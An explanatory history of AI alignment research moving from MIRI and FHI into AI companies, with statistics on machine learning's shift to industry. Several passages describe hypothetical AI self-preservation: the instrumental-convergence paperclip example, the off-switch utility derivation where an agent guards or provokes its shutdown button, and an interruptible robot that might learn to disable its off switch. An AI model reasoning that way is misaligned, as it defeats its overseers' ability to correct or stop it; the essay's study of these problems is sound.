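# How AI alignment research moved from independent institutes into AI companies

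## Alignment research before 2014 and what it means for a field to move

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially systems more capable than people. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity. That entity may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so the definition does not settle whose values should count.

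Around 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford did most alignment research. Both were small independent institutes, meaning nonprofit or university groups that do not build or sell AI systems. By 2023, the largest teams worked inside frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. These were chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. People commonly say that the field moved into industry. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on what the field consisted of beforehand.

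### Two small institutes

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest alignment institute, in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, wrote much of its early output. The institute began as a capabilities project with a safety condition. Its stated purpose, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from its tax filings, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. In 2001 the institute launched a programming language, Flare, to help build such an AI, but abandoned it in 2003.

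In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he reconsidered what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done and concluded that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him and everyone else. From then on, he would not proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He lost standing among people who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do practically any cognitive task that a person can. He wrote that, among them, a researcher who admitted to not being ready to write code looked like someone with nothing to offer.

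The institute changed direction more slowly than its founder. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and he worked there only on OpenCog, a software project aimed at AGI, until he stepped down in 2010. It also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference, from 2006 to 2012. In April 2013, after selling the summit and taking its present name, MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Money was tight throughout. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in his first fundraiser for the institute, over the winter of 2005–06, and in 2009 two former employees stole more than $100,000 from it.

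FHI had a more prestigious home, the University of Oxford, but not many more people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with a three-year grant funded by James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first recruits, counts three salaried researchers besides the director on the early staff in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Much of their paid work was on the ethics of human enhancement, funded by a European Union grant. Existential risk from AI (the risk that it might end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects) had long interested them, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

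The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) became an AI safety institute more or less by accident. In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The field that later moved into companies was not yet a mature academic one in 2014. FHI had specialised in it for about three years, and MIRI had made research its main business only the year before.

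### Theory on whiteboards

Much of the early work consisted of arguments about what a very capable machine would do, and two of these arguments influenced the field most.

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulated it, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis contradicts the idea that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and then do it. If Bostrom is correct, somebody has to give the machine good goals. But this is a claim about which minds are possible, and it does not establish which goals real AI systems are likely to end up with.

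In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives", because certain things help with almost any goal. This idea is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. A system has a reason to protect itself because it cannot achieve its goal if it no longer exists, to acquire resources because they are nearly always useful, and to resist changes to its goal because the old goal would then go unmet. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and it blocks its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

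Giving a machine a limited goal does not obviously help. A machine told to make one million paperclips and then switch itself off can never be quite certain that it has made a million, as Burden et al. explain. It therefore counts them again, and then has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

Together, the two theses remove a reason to expect good goals by default and add a reason to expect many different bad goals to lead to the same dangerous conduct. Their weak point is the assumption that an advanced AI would be an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that scores every possible outcome and always picks the action with the best average score. Burden et al. observe that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way. The argument is therefore strong for one kind of machine, but it leaves open whether engineers would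 ever build it.

MIRI's researchers took the idealised agent and tried to do mathematics on it, an approach that later went by the name of agent foundations. Between November 2012 and September 2013 they held four workshops on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection", reflection here meaning a system's reasoning about itself. A good specimen of the style is the problem of the off switch, which Armstrong and three MIRI researchers set out in a paper of 2015. Let R be the value the agent places on carrying on with its task, S the value it places on a shutdown, and p the probability that someone presses the button. The agent's expected value is then

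(1 − p)R + pS = R + p(S − R).

No choice of S, the agent's payoff for being shut down, produces an agent that simply lets people switch it off. If S is smaller than R, its expected payoff for continuing, the agent gains by lowering p, the probability of shutdown, so it guards the button. If S is larger, the agent gains by raising p, and it may misbehave on purpose until its overseers press the button. Setting S equal to R also fails, because R is an average over plans that may go well or badly. An agent that can provoke a shutdown after seeing how a plan turns out will keep the good results and take S in place of the bad ones. Since shutdown limits its losses, the agent does best by taking large gambles.

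That derivation doesn't require a computer, let alone compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. FHI's researchers worked in a central room ringed with whiteboards, the "whiteboard panopticon". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the room and a researcher who was briefly overjoyed there because he thought he had solved AI safety. Staff had no teaching duties. In California, much of the thinking appeared as blog posts, including a long debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might overtake people.

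Before 2014, the machines that alignment researchers were concerned with did not exist, and even the best formal model of one could not run because it needed infinite computing resources. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), dealt with this model, an ideal agent called AIXI that learns to act optimally wherever a general agent can. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, began their rapid advance only in 2012. While this was the case, a company could have offered a philosopher on a temporary contract in Oxford a better salary, but very little that would have improved his research.

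### Early ties to DeepMind

Legg did not think that this could last. He was an occasional and rather blunt critic of Yudkowsky, and in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he argued that it was risky to plan on solving Friendliness first and building AGI afterwards. He thought that people working on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Solving Friendliness would also take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who followed this plan would probably come second, and their work would not matter. Legg's aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that counted. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought AGI safety was nuts, so he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building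 AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome.

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell raised a different worry in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a donor to the Singularity Institute. According to GiveWell's notes (2011), he suggested that new tools for thinking about AI would make work done with existing tools moot before AGI arrived. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was on the first call of that exchange.

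Yudkowsky still held his view in October 2013. In a discussion of MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded, he said he knew of no technique that could turn a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. He said its builders would need to have worked with that level of concern from the start. This disagreement is central to the later history. If Yudkowsky was right, alignment researchers needed time and mathematics, and would learn little from being near a company's half-built systems. On Legg's view, they needed to work where the first powerful system was being built. Neither side had experimental evidence in 2013.

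Legg acted on his view by founding DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He had already been warning about AI in public for some time. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009, whose last slide was headed "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". Legg later told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its dangers to see how people reacted, because many found such talk "completely bonkers".

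The institutes gave DeepMind some of its first contacts. The Singularity Institute had already awarded Legg a $10,000 prize, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*. When Legg and Hassabis went to America to raise seed money, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, according to the blog Millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. LittleSis, a database of connections among influential people and a weak source, says Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing there. In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference, the institute's first on AI, where attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

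The people who worried about advanced AI and some of the people who set out to build it shared conferences and donors before DeepMind was a year old. But this was not a transfer of researchers. Legg and Hassabis did not leave jobs at MIRI or FHI to start DeepMind, and a founder brought the concern with safety to the company.

### Relocation and growth

A field can shift from one kind of organisation to another through relocation, when a researcher or a whole research programme leaves an institute for a company, or through growth at the destination, when companies start new alignment work with people who never worked at an institute. Many accounts conflate the two. The usual measure, industry share, is the part of a field's people, papers or other output that comes from companies, and it does not distinguish between them.

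A sentence such as "four-fifths of alignment research is now in industry" can describe two very different changes. In a hypothetical field, institutes employ 20 alignment researchers and companies employ none. If companies then hire 80 newcomers and the institutes keep all their staff, industry's share rises to 80% (80 of 100) although nobody has moved. The field is five times larger, and the institutes can do everything they did before. If 16 of the original 20 instead leave for companies and nobody new enters, industry's share is also 80% (16 of 20), but the field has not grown and the institutes have lost most of their staff.

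Some of the 80 newcomers might have joined an institute if no company had made them an offer. These people never moved from an institute to a company, but the institutes are smaller than they would otherwise have been, a difference that headcounts don't measure.

Researchers' careers are the most direct evidence that the field moved. Ough notes that Jan Leike spent a period at FHI, later led alignment at OpenAI and then went to Anthropic. But a researcher's job history doesn't explain why they moved, and the careers that are easy to trace belong to people who became prominent. Job titles also mislead, since a count of MIRI's staff in 2008 would include Goertzel, its director of research, who was working on OpenCog.

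Counting the affiliations printed on papers works on a larger scale, but it suits the field's early years badly because so much of the work was on blogs. MIRI later published the 2008 debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whose opening pages list its two authors under three institutions, George Mason University, FHI and MIRI. Armstrong was an FHI researcher when MIRI's press published his *Smarter Than Us* (2014). Counts of papers also miss any results that companies keep to themselves.

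Budgets show what funders were willing to pay for, but they seldom cover alignment alone. Sandberg reports that a fifth of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from Amlin, a reinsurance company, for a study of risk models in insurance. Alignment spending is even harder to separate inside a company, because an alignment team works on models and machines that its employer pays for anyway.

Participants' own accounts are often the only evidence of motive, but Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is neither unbiased nor complete. Even the story of the institute's origin is partly legend. Bostrom is supposed to have sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but Ough found the details hazy twenty years later. Small errors can also mislead readers. *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a post, gave the impression that two of the Singularity Institute's main donors had funded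 the company from the start. Tallinn replied that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company, and the post's author changed the text.

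## How machine learning research moved into industry, 2004 to 2025

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It is a far larger field than alignment research and began moving into companies earlier. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020.

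Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published those figures in the journal *Science* in 2023. MIT Sloan, the business school where Ahmed and Thompson worked, said they had found that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, traditionally the domain of universities. The three researchers separated the inputs to research (people, data and compute) from its outputs (papers, models and scores on standard tests). Companies' shares of these inputs and outputs have grown at very different speeds, and some have recently fallen.

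### Graduates and professors

The PhD figures are based on small numbers of graduates. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, takes them from a survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. In 2010, 76 new AI PhDs in that survey went into industry, 72 into academia and 6 into government.

In those counts, industry's share was 49% in 2010 and 66% in 2012, and it then stayed between 56% and 72% until 2021. If the 21% for 2004 is comparable (the two sets of figures agree for 2020), most of the rise happened before companies began their rush into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. After that, the number of new PhDs joining industry grew much more than the share, from 101 in 2012 to 280 in 2022.

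Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also tracked AI professors and other research faculty whom companies hired away. They found an eightfold increase since 2006, far faster than the growth of computer science faculty as a whole, but their index doesn't show how many people left. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, whose work *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises, counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, about 15 a year. They gathered the names by hand from LinkedIn and added authors' affiliations from Scopus, a database of publications, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Companies hired far more new graduates than professors from these universities, with 889 new PhDs going straight into industry between 2010 and 2018 alone, according to Stanford HAI's figures.

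Losing a professor can still do more damage than losing a graduate. Gofman and Jin found that AI startups founded by students from universities that had lost professors did worse at raising early funding, and that the departures affected PhD students most.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 researchers over two decades by matching people who had published AI papers to US Census employment records. These records show what happens later in a career, which surveys of graduates don't, and include people who stop publishing, whom counts based on papers miss. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer that isn't a university or a similar school, so it would include a nonprofit institute like MIRI.

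In data from Akcigit and colleagues, the number of AI researchers in industry rose from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to 18,000 in 2011–2021. Over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. These departures include PhD students who published a paper before graduating and joining a company such as Google, because Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper onwards.

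Companies find many of these people through academic rewards, such as having a paper accepted at a conference. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the study could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

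The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Men with an accepted paper were more likely to join a big company, while women with one were more likely to get a tenure-track job. The comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because it relies on referees' scores to capture most of the differences between the two groups. It is still much better evidence than the fact that companies employ people who publish a lot.

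The share of new PhDs going into industry has recently fallen a little. One chapter of Stanford HAI's index gives two figures for 2024, 62.75% and 65%, the latter down from a peak of 77% in 2022. The 2024 edition of the index had put the 2022 figure at 70.7%.

Comparing the 77% for 2022 with the 62.75% for 2024 would exaggerate the drop in industry's share, because the two figures have different denominators. In 2022, 280 new PhDs went into industry, which is 77% of the 362 who took jobs in industry, academia or government. The 2024 figure also counts graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. Including them in 2022 raises the total to about 396 and lowers industry's share to 70.7%. From 2022 to 2024, industry's share fell by about 8 points among all graduates and by about 12 among those who took jobs in the three sectors.

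The number of new AI PhDs going to industry has hardly changed since 2022, rising from 280 to 288, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. The chapter's list of highlights mistakenly describes industry's share, rather than the number, as flat. Stanford HAI sees these figures as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain, and they do count against the claim that companies take a growing share of each new class. But companies hired more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in any earlier year of the series, and two years of data on a few hundred people can't show that the long-term shift toward industry has reversed.

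### Compute, data and pay

The best-known turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a large margin. Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built it at the University of Toronto. AlexNet drew on ImageNet's millions of labelled pictures, graphics chips (GPUs) that could train much larger networks, and better methods. A year later Hinton sold a startup from his laboratory to Google and moved there with both students. Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI. Yann LeCun also stepped back from full-time work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research group.

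All three ingredients of AlexNet were available at a university in 2012, but academia later fell behind industry in compute. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson estimated the gap by comparing the number of parameters in each group's models, meaning the values adjusted during training. In 2021, industry's image-classification models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones.

At least in Canada, academics wanted much more compute than they could get. Records from the country's national computing platform for researchers show that academic demand for GPUs had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform could meet only about a fifth of it in recent years. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite these records as evidence that academics did not work with small models simply out of preference. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Thompson described academics as "priced out".

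Companies also collect data as part of their normal business. WhatsApp's users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and no university has anything similar.

Money was another factor. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion, though the corporate total covers far more than research. A fairer comparison may be with Google's parent company, Alphabet, which spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, changed its legal form that year and cited the need to invest in compute and talent as a reason. Spending has since grown much larger. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) puts the AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026, and mentions a reported offer from Meta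 to a single researcher of $250 million over four years.

Offers like that are highly unusual, but top pay in industry had been growing faster than top pay in academia for a decade. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Most of the increase in industry came after 2012. Average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22% in real terms, though probably in part because the growing field had taken in more PhD students and adjunct teachers, who earn little.

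Machine learning researchers who moved from a university to industry ended up earning 63% more than comparable researchers who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%.

The same companies offered better pay and more compute, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the movement. Census records offer some evidence for compute. From 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, more researchers under 40 left academia each year for large, long-established firms. The rate at which they left for smaller or younger firms stayed flat. Transformers improve steadily with more data and processing power, and the large firms had plenty of both. But those firms could also pay more than most startups, and Akcigit and colleagues show only that the change coincided with the transformer.

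Neither cause explains the early period very well. Nearly half of AI researchers in the United States already worked outside universities in 2001, when nobody was training very large neural networks and the gap in top pay was a fifth of what it later became. Industry had always employed many people in this field, and after 2012 it also acquired equipment that universities couldn't match and raised its top salaries.

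### Models and papers

Companies' advantage is clearest in the models themselves. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson took the ten largest AI models of each year, smoothed the results over three years, and found that industry's share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. To measure quality as well as size, they also looked at 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Industry, alone or together with universities, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. On one test of sentiment analysis, which means judging the emotional tone of a text, academia led 77% of the time until 2017, but no purely academic model led after 2020.

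The position was much the same in 2025. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from that year. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and universities on their own made one. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for being the best of their kind, historically important or heavily cited. A count that included all the small models from university laboratories would look different.

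The share of machine learning papers that comes from industry depends almost entirely on which papers one counts and how much company involvement a paper needs to qualify as industry research.

| Papers counted | Industry's share |
|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson) | 22% in 2000, 38% in 2020 |
| Papers at AI conferences that involve industry researchers (Miserocchi and colleagues) | over 45% |
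| AI papers by researchers in US employment records (Akcigit and colleagues) | 27% in 2001, 32% by 2019 |
| All AI publications whose authors' affiliations are known (Stanford HAI) | 11.5% in 2024 |

The top row counts a paper by five professors and one Google engineer as an industry paper. The bottom row covers the whole literature, about 258,000 publications in 2024, many of which no leading conference would have accepted. Academia produced 68.1% of those publications, and government institutions produced 12.4%, slightly more than companies did. In the United States, industry's share was higher, at about a quarter.

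Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a stricter measure, counting only papers whose acknowledgements name a company as a funder. The share of such papers at ten top conferences rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They treat these figures as lower bounds because much company involvement never appears in acknowledgements.

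Industry dominates the development of leading AI models but not the number of AI publications, and universities still publish research.

Papers with industry authors or company funding are more likely to be highly cited. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared conference papers by all-university, all-industry and mixed teams. Papers published by industry teams in 2015 were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be among the most cited 10% five years later. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers reached their threshold for high citation, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding.

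Industry's share of the most cited papers seems to have fallen, though. Of each year's 100 most cited AI papers, Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. Part of the drop is probably due to how papers are classified. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five, so the count of six must exclude papers that company researchers wrote with people elsewhere. The list will also change as the newer papers collect citations.

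A real decline is still possible. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies increasingly publish through their own channels and no longer need a top conference to get attention. They cite OpenAI as an example of a company that mostly publishes this way. Counts of papers miss such work, so falling counts are poor evidence that companies are doing less research.

### The research that universities still do

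Universities may still be where unusual ideas come from, even if they no longer build the leading models. Liang and colleagues scored papers as more atypical if they cited sources that seldom appear together, which they treat as a sign of novelty. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. The difference remained after adjusting for subfield, team size and the authors' seniority.

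Papers by mixed teams of company and university researchers tended to be well cited and conventional when the first and last authors, who usually lead the work, came from industry, but more novel and less cited when both came from universities. Mixed teams generally didn't combine the novelty of university research with the high citation counts of company research.

The measure is rough. Unusual references can be a sign of originality or just of an odd paper, and Liang and colleagues accept that citations may not capture novelty in the everyday sense. They also found that novel AI papers were not cited more often, although novel papers in other sciences generally are. One explanation they suggest is that AI moves so fast that a paper nobody notices at once is out of date before anyone finds it.

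In a 2020 study, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found evidence that industry narrows the range of research topics. AI researchers in the private sector tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and gave less attention to other kinds of AI, to the technology's social and ethical implications, and to its uses in fields such as health. This focus is unsurprising, since their employers own data centres. A topic that companies neglect doesn't necessarily suffer, because academics may take it up, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that some do.

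Liang and colleagues also describe an "industry bubble", in which company teams cite other company teams more than one would expect. Gnewuch and Ruas found the same tendency, but in their data company-funded papers cited one another only 2% more often than papers with other kinds of funding did.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that AI lacks the division found in many sciences, where universities do the basic research and companies apply it. The concentration of applied work in industry therefore matters more in AI. The transformer was an advance in basic research, but it came from Google, and companies put it into products almost immediately. Whoever leads the applied work also has a large influence on what basic research is about.

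The studies agree that researchers publish less after moving to industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia for industry with people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year relative to the university group, and their patents had increased more than sixfold from a low base. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the biggest technology companies with those who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company researchers' AI papers were down 46% relative to the tenure-track group, and their papers in the rest of computer science were down 65%.

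Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year when researchers move to companies, along with nearly 2,000 in other areas of computer science. They are cautious about the number, since people hoping for a job at Google may publish unusually hard just beforehand, which would make the fall in their output after they join look steeper. A thousand papers is a very small share of the quarter of a million AI publications a year, but the companies picked these researchers for their publications, so the missing papers would probably have been better than most.

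It is less clear whether their work also gets worse. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined the big companies produced more highly cited AI papers afterwards, and fewer in the rest of computer science. They report that *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) had found only a temporary rise in citations after a move. A later analysis, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, reports that novelty and impact both tend to decline. It also describes the people most likely to move as young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions. A decline is hard to interpret because researchers who move at the height of their success may well look worse afterwards wherever they work.

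Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want universities to keep enough compute and talent to check companies' models, or to build alternatives where the public interest calls for them. They don't want governments to aim for a particular academic share. As an example of such checking, they cite a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Microsoft, documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems.

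Buolamwini and Gebru could test those systems from the outside. To answer many of their questions about a current model, researchers need to know how its developer made it, and developers now share little of that information. According to Stanford HAI, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of their most resource-intensive models and how long they trained them.

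## 2014 to 2016: the first safety teams inside companies

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Fortune (2019) put the price at £400 million, and the magazine article *DeepMind and Google* put it at $600 million. Early investors, including Peter Thiel, who had supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million, made a 5,000% return. The sale gave DeepMind a wealthy owner, but its founders no longer controlled the company.

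Google also promised to set up an ethics board for AI. According to a news item from the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong praised the decision but worried about rapid job losses and mass surveillance in the shorter term.

Little is publicly known about what that board did. DeepMind's managers later tried to negotiate more independence from Google, and their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work from then on. It is unclear whether this was the board Google had promised in 2014, but it didn't put DeepMind under outside control.

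### Superintelligence and Puerto Rico

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. The New York Times (2018) described its effect on the discussion of AI as outsized and said some people would call it fear-mongering. Arguments that had circulated mostly among a few hundred blog readers and conference-goers now reached executives, journalists and ordinary AI researchers.

Some of these people met in Puerto Rico in January 2015, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI was a new Boston nonprofit staffed almost entirely by volunteers, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, paid for the whole event. The conference had 79 participants and three days of talks. FLI's published programme included a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The session's speakers included Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.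 Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI sat on the panel.

FLI also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. The wording was broad enough that signing didn't commit anyone to Bostrom's view of the risk, or to doing any research. But the letter made the subject more respectable and brought in money. Musk said that seeing so many leading researchers call AI safety important had persuaded him to give $10 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

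The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the first part of Musk's donation for a grants competition. About 300 researchers and groups applied, asking for a total of $105 million, and FLI chose 37. The amounts in FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to slightly less than the $7.1 million that FLI gave as its total.

| Recipient's institution | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 29 | $5.76 million |
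| Nonprofits | 7 | $0.75 million |
| IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory | 1 | $0.20 million |
| Companies | 0 | $0 |

MIRI received two of the nonprofit grants, worth about $299,000 in total. The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom, which FHI would share with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that this money would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people.

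If the field had kept growing this way, it would have moved into universities. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes FLI's programme as the first to seek out mainstream academics for this kind of work. It also explains why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker closely tied to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, helped review the applications.

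Open Philanthropy's staff liked the winning projects but thought that some cutting-edge topics, such as deep learning, were under-represented. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps partly because the budgets were small. Companies were also bidding hardest for deep learning researchers, so a small grant with a lot of paperwork had little appeal in that field.

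### The reasons for founding OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf while the researchers earned what they could at a startup.

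This email and many others became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and through OpenAI's blog posts. A reader compiled them as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The Verge (2026) lists an exchange from June 2015 among the trial exhibits, which The Decoder also describes. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the emails are still good evidence of what the founders told one another in 2015, before their legal dispute.

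In the June exchange, Altman wrote that the project should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November, Altman planned to include a rule in the organisation's bylaws that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

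When the founders discussed safety in these emails, they mostly meant who would control powerful AI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep AI's power from ending up with one company or person. Alignment is a separate problem, because an AI system could be available to everyone and still not do what its users intend. The founders wrote very little about how they would prevent that.

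Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that giving AI away would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make things worse. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, partly agreed. He thought that if AI advanced very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He said OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI, but he thought openness was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

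OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in promised funding. Musk had insisted on announcing about that much so that OpenAI would not look hopeless next to Google and Facebook. Like MIRI, it was a nonprofit, but its purpose was to build AI, so its alignment researchers worked in an organisation that also did capabilities research.

### Interrupting a learning agent

Researchers at the institutes and the companies were still writing papers together in 2016. That year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who was also affiliated with MIRI, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper addressed a version of the off-switch problem that MIRI and FHI researchers had studied the year before.

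"Safely Interruptible Agents" dealt with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and takes it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, trying to carry boxes therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

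The robot has treated the operator's interruptions as part of its task. An agent that could disable its own off button might learn to do so for the same reason.

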